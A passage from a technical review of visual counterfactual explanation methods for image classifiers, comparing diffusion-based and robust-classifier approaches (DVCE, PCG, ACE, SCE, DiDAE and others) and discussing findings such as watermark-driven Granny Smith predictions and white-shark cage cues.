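DVCE has the best FID and the most meaningful changes, but it alters the photograph about twice as much as the l1.5-search does. Participants most often found Blended Diffusion's images realistic, partly because the method sometimes failed to change the class. When the target for a siamang, a black gibbon, was "gorilla", it left the animal almost unchanged. About 80 per cent of participants found that picture realistic and 20 per cent found it meaningful.

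The comparison somewhat disadvantages the l1.5-counterfactuals, because their budget was 150, three times the one Boreiko and colleagues normally use, and larger budgets produce more artefacts. Augustin and colleagues defend the budget by noting that these counterfactuals still changed less than DVCE's. Participants in the earlier user study found l1.5-counterfactuals realistic more often (38.2 per cent), although the images and participants differed.

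More importantly, all three methods explained the same robust ResNet-50, and DVCE used neither a helper nor the cone projection. The results show that a diffusion model improves the pictures for a robust classifier, but the experiment did not test whether a helper can be used to explain an ordinary one.

For ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the evidence consists of example pictures. Augustin and colleagues applied DVCE with the cone projection to a Swin transformer, a ConvNeXt and an EfficientNet, using the same settings for all three. The main set of examples uses eight photographs with two target classes each, which gives 48 results across the three networks. In 47 of them, the explained network's confidence in the target class was at least 89 per cent. The exception was a lorikeet with African grey parrot as the target, for which EfficientNet's confidence was 45 per cent. The changes are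 recognisable. For instance, when a mosque was changed into a stupa or a church, most of the change was in the roofs and towers. But the researchers did not measure FID for these networks or ask participants about them.

In a second example, Ilanchezian and colleagues applied DVCE to photographs of the retina. When an ordinary classifier was the only guide, attempts to turn a healthy eye into one with diabetic retinopathy produced barely noticeable lesions. Yet the diffusion model removed lesions from diseased eyes even with the ordinary classifier guiding it. This suggests that the diffusion model may itself tend to make eyes look healthy. If so, a lesion that disappears is weaker evidence about the classifier than one that appears.

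The robust classifier must be able to recognize the target class, so one trained on ImageNet cannot be used for retinal disease. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Realistic Diffusion Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images*, the retinal study's code includes an ordinary and a robust classifier for each of three tasks, two with retinal photographs and one with cross-sectional scans. To explain its ordinary classifier, a hospital would therefore have to train a robust one for the same diagnoses. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* avoids this extra training by filtering the gradient with a classifier implicit in the diffusion model.

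### A distance made from robust features

Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), the method of Zaher and colleagues, uses a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 as its helper. PCG uses only the activations in the network's layers, to measure how different two images are, so the helper need not be able to classify the target class.

The images come from StyleGAN2, a generator $g$ that turns a list of numbers $z$, the latent code, into a picture. An encoder finds the code for a given photograph. PCG then works with a whole path of codes $z_0,\dots,z_T$, where $z_0$ belongs to the photograph and $z_T$ to the counterfactual. With $T=10$ in most experiments, it measures the path by its energy:

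$$E=\frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{N_k}\big\lVert h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $h_k(x)$ is the list of the $N_k$ activations in the helper's $k$-th selected layer. The energy is low if the robust features change little in total and by similar amounts at each step. A path that minimises this energy approximates a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line in a curved space.

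The optimisation has two phases. In the first, $z_T$ is the code of some real image of the target class, say a dog if the photograph shows a cat. The algorithm keeps both ends fixed and moves the codes in between for 200 steps to lower the energy. In the second phase, which takes 300 steps, it releases $z_T$ and minimises

$$E+\lambda\,L\big(c,\,f(g(z_T))\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss of the ordinary classifier $f$ for the target class. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps. At the same intervals, the algorithm looks along the path for the image nearest the photograph that the classifier still assigns to the target class, makes it the new endpoint, and fills in the shortened path with new intermediate codes. The dog gradually becomes as much like the original cat as the classifier's decision allows.

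A distance built from robust features cannot by itself separate explanations from attacks, although Zaher and colleagues maintain that it can. They write that their distance is large for adversarial changes, but their formula implies that it is small, because robust features hardly respond to adversarial noise and such noise therefore adds almost nothing to the energy. Suppose a robust helper has the single feature $u+0.04v$, where $u$ is the outline and $v$ the grain from the two-feature example. Changing the grain by 0.025 is enough to flip the ordinary classifier, but the distance for that change is only 0.001, compared with 1 for changing the outline by 1. A search for the nearest image that flips the decision would return noise again.

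PCG's results are probably due more to its starting point. It begins with a real image of the target class and moves towards the original photograph, so the visible features of that class are present from the start and the search only has to keep them. The generator also limits how much noise can enter the image.

The experiments do not separate these influences. Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with four methods that also search over latent codes, and all four start from the photograph. VSGD follows the classifier's gradient. REVISE adds a penalty on pixel distance. RSGD adjusts its steps to a geometry based on pixels, and RSGD-C to one based on the explained classifier's own features. The most informative comparison would have been PCG with an ordinary network as the helper, but the researchers used such a network only to draw paths between two given images. Those paths showed more fading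 and more abrupt changes than those drawn with a robust network.

The main results are for an ordinary VGG-19 classifier on AFHQ, a collection of cat, dog and wild animal faces. LPIPS uses the features of a neural network to measure how different two images look. The semantic margin is positive if a counterfactual lies nearer, in the features of a separate robust network, to training images of the target class than to other images.

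| Method | FID | R-FID | LPIPS from the photograph | Semantic margin | Target class reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 | −0.48 | 98% |
| VSGD | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 | −0.14 | 92% |
| RSGD | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 94% |
| PCG | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 95% |

PCG scores much better than the other methods on every measure except how often it reaches the target class. R-FID and the semantic margin both use robust features, as PCG does, so they are not fully independent tests, but PCG also scores better on FID and LPIPS. The exact figures are uncertain, because PCG's semantic margin is 0.74 here but 0.42 in another experiment with what appears to be the same set-up. Even 0.42 is far above the other methods' margins.

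One result fits poorly with the paper's account of the competing methods. REVISE stays closer to the photograph than PCG in l2-distance (0.73 against 1.14 on AFHQ), and Zaher and colleagues describe its published examples as adversarial. Yet its distance in robust features is 2.70, nine times PCG's. Imperceptible noise should barely affect those features, so REVISE's pictures probably also contain visible distortions, which would be a separate flaw.

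### Explaining a robust classifier instead

Zaher and colleagues also tested what happens when the explained classifier is itself robust. They took the robust ResNet-50 that supplies PCG's distance, fine-tuned it to classify the animal faces, and explained it with VSGD, the simplest of the competing methods. They compared the results with those of VSGD and PCG on ordinary classifiers.

| Method and explained classifier | FID | R-FID | LPIPS from the photograph |
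|---|---|---|---|
| VSGD, ordinary | 25.4 | 39.7 | 0.89 |
| VSGD, robust | 13.2 | 16.6 | 0.41 |
| PCG, ordinary | 8.5 | 9.4 | 0.23 |

Switching VSGD to a robust classifier closes about three quarters of its gap to PCG on each measure, without a distance term, a path or a starting image from the target class. PCG still scores better, and its pictures have fewer artefacts in the fur and face. But the two best rows are for different networks. A developer who can replace the classifier could get much of the benefit from a robust one and a very simple search. PCG is for developers who have to explain the network they already use.

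PCG also needs a good generator for the kind of image being explained. Zaher and colleagues used an existing generator for human faces and trained StyleGAN2 on animal faces and on plant leaves, which took about 140 hours on H100 graphics processors for each. Each of the three collections shows one kind of object in a similar position, whereas DVCE handles the thousand varied classes of ImageNet. Once the generator is trained, PCG takes 3.4 minutes for an image of 512 by 512 pixels, about twice as long as VSGD.

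### Does the helper supply the features?

The main objection to these methods is that the visible features may come from the robust classifier or the generative model rather than from the classifier being explained. That classifier's high confidence in the target class does not rule this out, because a realistic image of the class contains all of its usual cues at once.

In the two-feature example, suppose a method turns a typical positive image into a typical negative one, $(-1,\,-0.02)$. The ordinary classifier, whose score is $4u+800v$, classifies the new image as negative with high confidence. So do a classifier that uses only the grain ($800v$) and one that uses only the outline ($4u$). In all three cases, a person sees the outline reverse. The explanation is valid and realistic, but it is wrong for the grain-only classifier because that classifier ignores the outline.

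PCG has the same weakness in another form. On a straight path between the two typical images, all three classifiers change their decision at the midpoint, so choosing the nearest image that still belongs to the target class would return practically the same picture for each of them. The later gradient steps might separate the three, but mainly through grain that nobody can see. In this search, the features come from the target-class image at the start, and the classifier mostly determines how far back the search can go. Zaher and colleagues ran PCG with 15 different starting images per photograph. For cats turned into dogs, the results were only about a fifth as far apart in LPIPS as random pairs of dogs. This suggests that no single starting image dictates the result, although all the starting images showed dogs.

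For DVCE, the strongest evidence that the ordinary classifier responds to the helper's features comes from the test of cone angles. When Augustin and colleagues turned a Chesapeake Bay retriever into a golden retriever, ConvNeXt's confidence rose from 1 per cent with the narrowest cone to 39 per cent at 15 degrees, 84 per cent at 30 and 96 per cent at 50. ConvNeXt's own gradient had almost no effect, presumably because the diffusion model removed the noise, so the helper's visible changes must have raised its confidence. This happened with only one photograph, though. With five of the other six, the confidence was at least 95 per cent at every angle, and the helper made no measurable difference to it.

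Augustin and colleagues also explained the same three ordinary networks with each of three robust helpers, a ResNet-50 and two transformers, on two photographs. Changing the helper altered the resulting pictures about as much as repeating the process with different random noise, so the features are not specific to one helper. But all three helpers classify the same ImageNet photographs and were fine-tuned in the same way for robustness in several norms. They may well have learned the same features, in which case swapping them would change little even if all the features in the pictures came from the helper.

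A photograph of a bell pepper gives a more telling test of whether the helper simply passes on its own features. When the target was "Granny Smith", the counterfactual for the helper, a robust ResNet-50, contained text, a spurious feature of that class that the explained networks may lack. If the helper simply passed on its features, text should also have appeared in the counterfactuals for ConvNeXt and the Swin transformer, but it did not. However, this is only one photograph, and the text may have disappeared because the helper has less influence inside the cone than when it guides the search alone.

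A proper test would vary the explained classifier and the helper separately. One could train two ordinary classifiers, one of them on data in which a small visible mark has been planted in every image of the target class, and train two helpers in the same way. One would then run all four combinations on the same photographs with the same random noise. If the pictures explain the classifier, the mark should appear whenever the classifier relies on it, whichever helper is used. If the mark appears only when the helper relies on it, the pictures describe the helper. The worst result for a developer would be that the classifier relies on the mark but the pictures don't show it because the helper never learned it, since this hidden reliance is what the developer hopes to discover. For PCG, the test would also need starting images with and without the mark.

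Two checks need no new training. The first is to run DVCE again with a random direction in place of the ordinary classifier's gradient. If the same features appear, the ordinary classifier did not cause them. The second is to restore the original pixels where a visible feature has appeared in a finished counterfactual, then measure the ordinary classifier's confidence again. If removing the golden retriever's coat leaves the confidence unchanged, the classifier was not responding to the coat.

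## Using a generative model instead of a robust classifier

In 2020, Augustin and colleagues concluded that a search over pixel values needs a robust classifier. Several groups have since tried to explain ordinary classifiers by using a generative model, usually a diffusion model, to keep noise out of the generated image. If this works, a developer can explain the accurate network already in use without needing a second, adversarially robust one.

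### An attack through a diffusion filter

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, keep the usual attack but change what the classifier sees. In their method, Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations (ACE), the attack alters an image $x'$, and the classifier $f$ receives a filtered copy of it:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;L\big(c,\,f(F_\tau(x'))\big)+\lambda\,d(x,x')$$

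$L$ is the loss for the target class $c$, and $d$ is the l1- or l2-distance from the original photograph $x$. The filter $F_\tau$ adds the amount of noise that corresponds to step $\tau$ of a diffusion model, then runs the model's denoising steps to get back to a clean image. For faces from the CelebA dataset, Jeanneret and colleagues set $\tau$ to 5 out of 50 steps so that a filtered photograph looks like the original and the classifier gives both the same label.

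At each of 50 attack steps, ACE draws new noise, filters the current image and computes the loss. It then backpropagates through all five denoising steps to update $x'$. A pattern that the filter removes cannot lower the loss, so the gradient hardly pushes $x'$ towards it, and the changes that remain are those that survive denoising.

The filter also changes details that have nothing to do with the decision, such as the hairstyle when the classifier is judging whether someone is smiling. ACE therefore ends with a repair stage. It finds the areas where the altered image differs most from the photograph and enlarges them slightly to form a mask. It then adds noise to the altered image and denoises it again. Before each denoising step, it replaces everything outside the mask with an equally noisy copy of the original photograph, a technique taken from RePaint, a method for filling in missing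 parts of images. The finished counterfactual matches the photograph outside the mask.

Without the help of a robust classifier, DVCE produced almost no visible change when explaining an ordinary classifier, although it uses a diffusion model like ACE. One likely reason is that DVCE adds noise to the photograph once, while ACE adds new noise at every step. A faint pattern that survives denoising with one sample of noise often won't survive with the next. ACE's main tests were also easier, since changing a smile requires a smaller edit than turning a ladybug into a weevil.

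Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE on ordinary DenseNet121 classifiers for smiling and for age. They compared it with DiME, their earlier method, which guides the diffusion process itself. They measured split FID, which compares counterfactuals with photographs other than their originals; face similarity, using a face-recognition network; and the number of facial attributes changed, using another network.

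| Task and method | FID | Split FID | Face similarity | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, DiME | 3.17 | 4.89 | 0.73 | 3.72 |
| Smiling, ACE with l1 | 1.27 | 3.97 | 0.87 | 2.94 |
| Smiling, ACE with l2 | 1.90 | 4.56 | 0.87 | 2.77 |
| Age, DiME | 4.15 | 5.89 | 0.67 | 3.13 |
| Age, ACE with l1 | 1.45 | 4.12 | 0.78 | 3.20 |
| Age, ACE with l2 | 2.08 | 4.62 | 0.80 | 2.94 |

ACE beats DiME on every CelebA measure except the number of attributes that the l1 version changes when it alters a person's age. Jeanneret and colleagues, however, write that ACE wins on all of them. The repair stage accounts for part of the lead, because leaving pixels unchanged improves ordinary FID. When the altered attribute is smiling, the l1 version's FID is 60 per cent lower than DiME's, but its split FID is only 19 per cent lower.

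The flip rate, the share of counterfactuals that the classifier assigns to the target class, is less certain. For age with the l2-distance, Jeanneret and colleagues report 99.4 per cent, but *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists 77.5 per cent for the same method and task. Neither paper explains the difference.

ACE was less successful with classifiers of more varied images. Jeanneret and colleagues tested it on three pairs of ImageNet classes with a ResNet50. With the l2-distance, ACE flipped the classifier's decision for 97 per cent of images of Egyptian and Persian cats and 81 per cent of images of zebras and sorrel horses. With the l1-distance, the rate for zebras and sorrels was 47 per cent. In some zebra images, ACE added a stable-like background as well as a brown coat.

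ACE succeeded in 99.9 per cent of its searches on a classifier that decides whether a car should drive on or slow down, and it painted the colours of traffic lights onto buildings. No driver would brake for a patch of red on a wall, so the picture fools the classifier, but it also shows what fooled the classifier, much like the 8 without its tail.

### The robustness is in the filter

Jeanneret and colleagues describe their aim as "robustifying brittle classifiers" without changing the weights. If that description is accurate, ACE is a poor counterexample to the claim that robustness is necessary. ACE attacks the filter and classifier together, $f(F_\tau(x'))$. Most patterns that fool $f$ alone should fail against this combination, and a classifier that resists such patterns is robust. The new noise at each step resembles the randomised smoothing that Kaur and colleagues studied, which also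 produced meaningful gradients. ACE therefore still searches pixel values on a robust classifier, but the robustness comes from a diffusion model rather than adversarial training. In any case, Augustin and colleagues made their claim about searches that use no generative model.

Using a diffusion model for robustness avoids the lower accuracy of a robust classifier, because the diffusion model and the original classifier together give ordinary photographs nearly the same labels as the classifier alone. An explanation counts as successful only if the final image changes the original classifier's decision. The method requires a diffusion model trained on the right kind of image, and each explanation takes about 500 passes through that model.

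It is unclear how robust the combination is, because Jeanneret and colleagues did not measure its robust accuracy. One of their ablations suggests that the attack partly adapts to the filter. The search uses a shortened denoising schedule to save time. When the researchers passed the altered images through the full schedule, the flip rate fell from 99.8 to 93.4 per cent for smiling and from 99.6 to 93.5 per cent for age. A few of the changes evidently flipped the classifier's decision only with the shortened filter or with no filter.

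A generative model does not automatically keep noise out. *Looking in the mirror* describes a generator that turns points in the classifier's feature space into images. When the training objective included a plain penalty on distance from the original photograph, the generator learned to add imperceptible noise that changed the classifier's decision. That generator was trained with feedback from the classifier, whereas ACE's diffusion model was trained only to denoise photographs, which did not expose it to the classifier's weaknesses.

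### Later methods

In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu and colleagues object to robust helpers because they can obscure what the explained classifier contributes. Their method, ECED, first uses a saliency map to mark the region that matters most for the original class. It then attacks the compressed image code used by Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, and sets the gradient to zero outside that region. This pruning slows the search but does not turn it round. If $g$ is the full gradient and $m\odot g$ the part inside the mask, then

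$$\langle m\odot g,\;g\rangle=\lVert m\odot g\rVert_2^2\ge 0$$

so a small step along the pruned gradient still raises the confidence in the target class, unless nothing is left of the gradient. For a ResNet50, every cheetah became a cougar and every cougar a cheetah, with an FID of 47.0 against 70.2 for ACE with the l1-distance. The comparison is rough, because Luu and colleagues copied ACE's figures from its paper and used larger images.

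A more serious weakness of ECED is that Stable Diffusion also receives the name of the target class as text. A generator prompted with "cheetah" will tend to add spots whether or not the classifier uses them, so the objection to robust helpers applies at least as strongly to this generator. Running ECED with the text but without the classifier's gradient would show how much of the cheetah's appearance comes from the prompt.

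The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) of Bender and colleagues addresses a different problem. Classifiers also make isolated mistakes on realistic images, as Stutz and colleagues found, so keeping a search among realistic images does not prevent adversarial flips. A search for the nearest flip is likely to end at one of these mistakes. SCE therefore smooths the classifier's gradients. Averaging the gradient over neighbouring images would do this but take too much computation, so SCE trains a second network to imitate the classifier and follows that network's gradients through a diffusion filter. The search stops once the original classifier changes its decision.

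The imitation is trained with images altered by an adversary, blends of two images, and softened labels. Training a network to give the same outputs when an adversary alters its inputs is essentially adversarial training, except that the target outputs come from another classifier. SCE therefore brings back the robust helper, although Bender and colleagues report no robust accuracy for it. Its advantage over the helper in DVCE is that it learned from the classifier it helps to explain.

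SCE relies heavily on its smoothed imitation of the classifier. In one test on images of plain squares on a plain background, SCE changed the classifier's decision on every image. Without the smoothed imitation, the rate fell to 2 per cent.

FiRe, the method of Zeng and colleagues, is designed mainly to speed up the search. It mixes the photograph with noise in a ratio of 60 to 40 and keeps the noise level fixed. A generative model predicts a clean image from the mixture in a single step. The classifier scores that image, and the method uses the classifier's gradient to update the noisy mixture, up to 15 times. A mask computed from the classifier's gradients limits where the image can change, and the search stops when the classifier's confidence reaches 85 per cent. For the smiling attribute on CelebA, every counterfactual reached its target class, with an FID of 0.69, and a thousand pictures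 took 6.4 minutes. These figures don't show whether any of the counterfactuals are adversarial.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, give up gradient search altogether. Their method, DiDAE, uses a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that other systems build on. One example is CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. The foundation model turns the photograph into a list of numbers $z$. A dictionary supplies directions $v_k$ in this space, which ideally correspond to single concepts such as hair colour. DiDAE changes one of them:

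$$z'=z+(c_k'-c_k)\,v_k$$

The number $c_k$ measures how strongly component $k$ is present in the photograph, and $c_k'$ is the largest or smallest value of $c_k$ found among a set of real images. A diffusion model then renders $z'$ as a picture, keeping the pose and layout of the original. The classifier is used only through a linear approximation, which determines whether to increase or decrease the component.

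DiDAE is an exception to the requirement for a robust classifier. An adversarial search finds weaknesses because it follows the classifier's gradient in thousands of directions, while DiDAE can only move along the directions in its dictionary and within the range of real images. However, it does not guarantee that the decision will change. On CelebA, with a classifier for blond hair, DiDAE produced 14 counterfactuals per second, while SCE needed about 50 seconds for one. But only 59 per cent of the photographs yielded a flip that also carried over to a second classifier, compared with 97 per cent for SCE. Many of DiDAE's failures occurred because the classifier relied on both hair colour and sex, so changing only one left the other as evidence for the original class.

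### Testing whether a flip is adversarial

Carrying a flip over to a second classifier has become the usual test in this line of work. In the paper on SCE, Bender and colleagues train a new copy of the explained classifier from a different random starting point, using the original's answers as the labels. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the copy's decision:

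$$\mathrm{NA}=\frac{\text{flips that also change the copy's decision}}{\text{all flips of the original classifier}}$$

If a change to the image exploits a quirk in one network's weights, the copy probably doesn't share that quirk and will still predict the old label. A change to a feature that both networks learned should affect both predictions.

The rate excludes every failed search, so the table lists the flip rate before it. Both are for ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers. FastDiME is a faster version of DiME, and the tissue images come from a tumour-detection dataset.

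| Method | Smiling | Blond hair | Squares | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99% / 98% | 51% / 80% | 3% / 100% | 57% / 29% |
| DiME | 100% / 91% | 92% / 64% | 32% / 28% | 93% / 45% |
| FastDiME | 100% / 78% | 75% / 52% | 24% / 37% | 78% / 60% |
| SCE | 81% / 93% | 91% / 98% | 100% / 96% | 53% / 100% |

ACE's perfect score on the squares counts only the 3 per cent of searches that succeeded. On the tissue images, seven in ten of its flips did not transfer, even though a diffusion model had processed every image. Researchers most often compare these methods on the smiling task, but it is the easiest of the four, and success on it does not reliably predict success on the others.

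A high non-adversarial rate does not prove that people can see the change. In the two-feature example, a second classifier trained on the same images would learn the same score, $4u+800v$, so changing the grain $v$ by slightly more than 0.025 would flip both classifiers. The rate would be 100 per cent, but the picture would look the same. Real networks share faint features too. Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed photographs towards a target class and relabelled them as that class. New networks trained on these photographs learned to classify unaltered ones. The rate detects flips that depend on one network's weights, so it can miss changes that are meaningless to a person.

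The test can also reject a good explanation. The copy's decision boundary never coincides exactly with the original's, so a counterfactual that stops just past the original's boundary may not cross the copy's, however visible and relevant the change. The test therefore favours methods that overshoot. And if the original classifier relies on a quirk that the copy did not learn, a picture that exposes the quirk counts as adversarial, even though a developer would very much want to see it.

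SCE has a further advantage in this comparison over methods that follow the original classifier's gradients. It searches for counterfactuals with one imitation of the classifier, and the test then scores them with another.

In the DiDAE paper, Bender and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, which is that a pattern fooling every classifier trained on the same data would pass the test. They suspect that their own earlier method, SCE, benefited from this. On randomly chosen faces, SCE often painted masks and textures that no longer looked like part of a face, yet 96.5 per cent of its flips carried over. DiDAE's rate was lower, at 82.7 per cent, although its pictures looked like ordinary photographs of people with different hair.

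Bender and colleagues give more weight to Gain, the share of a classifier's errors, averaged over groups of images, that disappears after retraining with the counterfactuals. On this measure the order reverses, with 35.5 per cent for DiDAE and 23.4 for SCE, although SCE's figure comes from a single run. Their claim that Gain is immune to meaningless changes, because these teach the classifier nothing, is too strong. Retraining on invisibly altered images with their old labels is a form of adversarial training, which can change what a network relies on. Gain also depends on who decides which counterfactuals to train on. But the final measurement uses real photographs, and a trick shared by two networks cannot raise Gain directly.

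DiDAE also checks each rendered picture by feeding it back into the foundation model, and counts a flip only if the intended component actually changed. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to associate jets of water with fireboats. The linear approximation predicted 444 flips from changing the water-jet component. Of the rendered pictures, 109 changed the real classifier's decision, and 92 of those also passed the check. For another component, only 4 of 309 predicted flips survived. The check confirms only that the component's value changed as intended, so a person still has to judge whether the component corresponds to anything recognisable.

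### Whose features are in the picture?

The main worry about DVCE also applies to these methods. Even a counterfactual that changes the predictions of other networks can mislead if the generative model supplied the visible features. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that such methods explain one black box with another. Viewers cannot tell from the resulting image which parts reflect the classifier's decision boundary and which reflect what the generator learned about typical images.

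The classifier that uses only the grain, with the score $800v$, shows how this can happen in a method like ACE. Suppose that the filter is strong enough to erase the grain, and that it then adds the grain that usually accompanies the image's outline. After filtering, every image with a clearly positive outline scores about +16, and every image with a clearly negative one scores about −16. The search can therefore change the decision only by reversing the outline. Starting from a positive image, it produces a picture with a negative outline and matching grain, which the classifier also labels negative without the filter. The viewer wrongly concludes that the classifier uses the outline.

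Real filters are milder, but ACE's experiments show some of this effect. Jeanneret and colleagues measured how far the changes in facial attributes departed from the correlations between attributes in CelebA. When they passed the altered images through the diffusion model again, without the classifier, the mismatch for smiling fell from 3.05 to 1.68. They see this as evidence that the model has learned how attributes depend on one another, which is good for realism. It also means that the model adjusts attributes by itself. If smiling people in the photographs tend to have redder cheeks, the model may redden the cheeks of anyone it makes smile.

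The counterfactuals for a smiling classifier trained on larger CelebA pictures suggested that it responded to high cheekbones and red cheeks. Jeanneret and colleagues tested this by photographing people. The classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up raised its confidence further. The counterfactuals for age had suggested that frowning makes the classifier more likely to label people as old, and a photograph of a frowning volunteer did change the label from young to old. These tests are very small, but they are the best evidence that a generator-based explanation can be right about an ordinary classifier, because no generator had altered the photographs.

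There is also evidence for the opposite worry. Mertes and colleagues had used the generative method GANterfactual on chest X-rays. Kelly and colleagues trained it on brain scans and on photographs of skin lesions, and its counterfactuals resembled one another far more than the original images did. They infer that the generator had learned one transformation that changes the classifier's prediction and applied it to every image. The brain scans came from only 110 patients and the researchers used the default settings, so a better-trained generator might have produced more varied counterfactuals. But hospitals often have no more data than that.

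Their own method uses no generative model. To change "no tumour" to "tumour", it finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels as a tumour, then finds which of that scan's pixels the classifier needs for its decision. It moves the pixels in a small patch of the healthy-looking scan towards the values of those pixels until the label changes. With a limit of 0.25 on the perceptual distance LPIPS, the method succeeded on 85 per cent of 560 brain scans, more than either generative method within that limit. On the skin photographs, the generative methods succeeded more often once larger changes were allowed.

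A strong point of these pictures is that every change in them comes from evidence the classifier demonstrably uses. But nothing prevents the patch from being an adversarial example. Kelly and colleagues accept this, since a developer should know if a trivial change produces a diagnosis of cancer. Their pictures show where the classifier is sensitive and how small a change can alter its diagnosis, but not necessarily what it has learned a tumour looks like.

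Searching in pixel space with a robust classifier avoids both difficulties, because there is no generator to add anything and the changes are usually visible. For example, Santurkar and colleagues got blue sky when they tried to generate horses. A generator trained for realism would probably have produced a convincing horse instead. However, the explanation still holds only for the robust network, not the one in use.

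The squares allow a more direct test of faithfulness, because their designers know what the classifier relies on. The label depends on the square's brightness, but in the training images the background is usually bright or dark along with it. Because the background covers more pixels, the network learns to rely mainly on it. A faithful counterfactual should therefore change the background more than the square. Bender and colleagues divided how often each method did this by how often the network relied on the background, so 100 per cent is ideal. SCE scored 104 per cent, ACE 37, FastDiME 7 and DiME 0. All four use a diffusion model, so using one does not ensure faithfulness. SCE, the method with a robust imitation of the classifier, came closest to the ideal by a wide margin.

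When Bender and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with four training runs and a revised score, SCE reached 82 per cent and DiDAE 97, without any robust component. However, the researchers had trained DiDAE's image encoder on the true brightness and position of every square, which helped it. Neither comparison included a robust classifier explained in pixel space.

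## What the counterfactuals have revealed about classifiers

Visual counterfactual explanations are useful in practice if people learn something true about a classifier from them. The best-documented case comes from Boreiko and colleagues, who used a network robust to several norms to change ImageNet photographs into related classes. When the target was "Granny Smith", a green apple, the l1.5-counterfactuals repeatedly contained marks that looked like writing. For example, an altered photograph of a bell pepper, which the network classified as a Granny Smith with 94 per cent confidence, had gained something like lettering.

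### The watermarked apples

Hardly any of the training photographs of Granny Smith apples contain text as part of the scene, so the researchers suspected watermarks, the faint lettering that picture agencies put on their images to protect them. They looked through all 1,300 photographs and found watermarks on 90, including 53 from one agency, iStockphoto. Other ImageNet classes also include watermarked pictures, but apparently none has so many with the same mark.

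The watermark's effect was still only a hypothesis. The search had changed many pixels at once, so something other than the lettering could have raised the confidence, and the training photographs showed only how the network might have learned to associate the watermark with Granny Smiths. To test the hypothesis, Boreiko and colleagues put a copy of the iStockphoto watermark on real test photographs and changed nothing else. The network classified the watermarked bell pepper as a Granny Smith with 65 per cent confidence. They then added the watermark to the whole test set and measured precision, the share of images classified as Granny Smith that actually show one.

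| Network | Precision, without and with watermark | Other photographs classified as Granny Smith | The same count for an average class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1%, 43.8% | 14, 27 | 12.8, 14.9 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 90.3%, 53.2% | 3, 22 | 7.2, 11.3 |
| Noisy Student EfficientNet-B7 | 90.3%, 68.3% | 3, 13 | 4.0, 4.8 |

The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, which fit a test set with 30 photographs per class. The watermark drew only 10 to 19 more photographs, out of about 30,000, into the Granny Smith class, so it seldom decides the classification by itself, and the fall in precision makes its effect look larger than it is. The watermark also lowered the overall accuracy of all three networks, and that of the ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.0 to 62.3 per cent. Boreiko and colleagues attribute this to lines in the watermark that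 resemble a bow, a safety pin or a reel. General damage to the pictures does not fully explain the effect on Granny Smith, however, because that class gained 19 wrong images on the ordinary ResNet-50, compared with about four for an average class.

The results for the two ordinary networks matter most. Boreiko and colleagues had found the lettering on a robust network that classifies only 57.5 per cent of test images correctly, and few developers would use such a network for anything except explanations. The discovery would have been of little use if only that network had the flaw, but the ordinary ResNet-50 and the EfficientNet, which is 86.6 per cent accurate, have it too. A developer can therefore look for suspicious features on a robust network trained on the same data, and then test them directly on the network in use.

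The EfficientNet was also trained on JFT-300M, a much larger private dataset, and Boreiko and colleagues suggest that this dataset contains the same watermarks. It may, but training on ImageNet's labelled photographs would be a sufficient explanation.

In the bell-pepper experiment with DVCE, the robust helper's text did not appear for two ordinary networks. This is poor evidence that those two networks ignore the watermark, because the watermark test found that two other ordinary networks respond to it. DVCE may have left out a weak cue.

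Two further controls would strengthen the case. One is to add a different watermark, to see whether iStockphoto's has a special effect. The other is to retrain a network without the 53 photographs and repeat the test.

### Cages and anglers

Boreiko and colleagues made the second discovery when they altered a photograph of a coral reef. When the target was "tiger shark", a shark appeared from the left, but when it was "white shark", only a grid-like pattern appeared. Such grids appeared very often for white sharks but not for tiger sharks or hammerheads. A likely reason is that many training photographs of white sharks include parts of the cage that protects the photographer. The network seems to have learned the bars so well that adding them is an easier way to reach "white shark" than drawing the animal.

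The counterfactual showed this without requiring a photograph of a white shark. A saliency map can only highlight parts of an existing picture, so it would reveal the cage only if someone happened to examine a photograph that contained one.

The third case resembles RATIO's pictures of fish, in which people also appeared. Counterfactuals for the tench, a popular catch among anglers, sometimes contained human fingers or even faces. Researchers already knew that the training photographs of tench are full of people, so this result mainly served to check that the method finds a known problem. The l2-counterfactuals also exposed the writing, the bars and the people, while the l1-counterfactuals contained too many artefacts to be useful.

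Boreiko and colleagues tested only one of the three findings, the watermark, by intervention. For the cages and the anglers, they only inspected the training photographs. The robust network very likely uses both cues, because the search found them repeatedly from different starting images. They did not establish whether ordinary networks use these cues, or whether a cage alone would make such a network predict a shark.

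### A search through all of ImageNet

A spurious feature is a cue that appears with a class in the training data but isn't part of the object. Finding such features by looking at counterfactuals depends on luck, since somebody has to pick the right target class and notice the feature. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) systematically searched all thousand ImageNet classes for harmful spurious features. They counted a feature as harmful only if it was enough on its own to make the classifier predict the class, with no object of that class in the picture.

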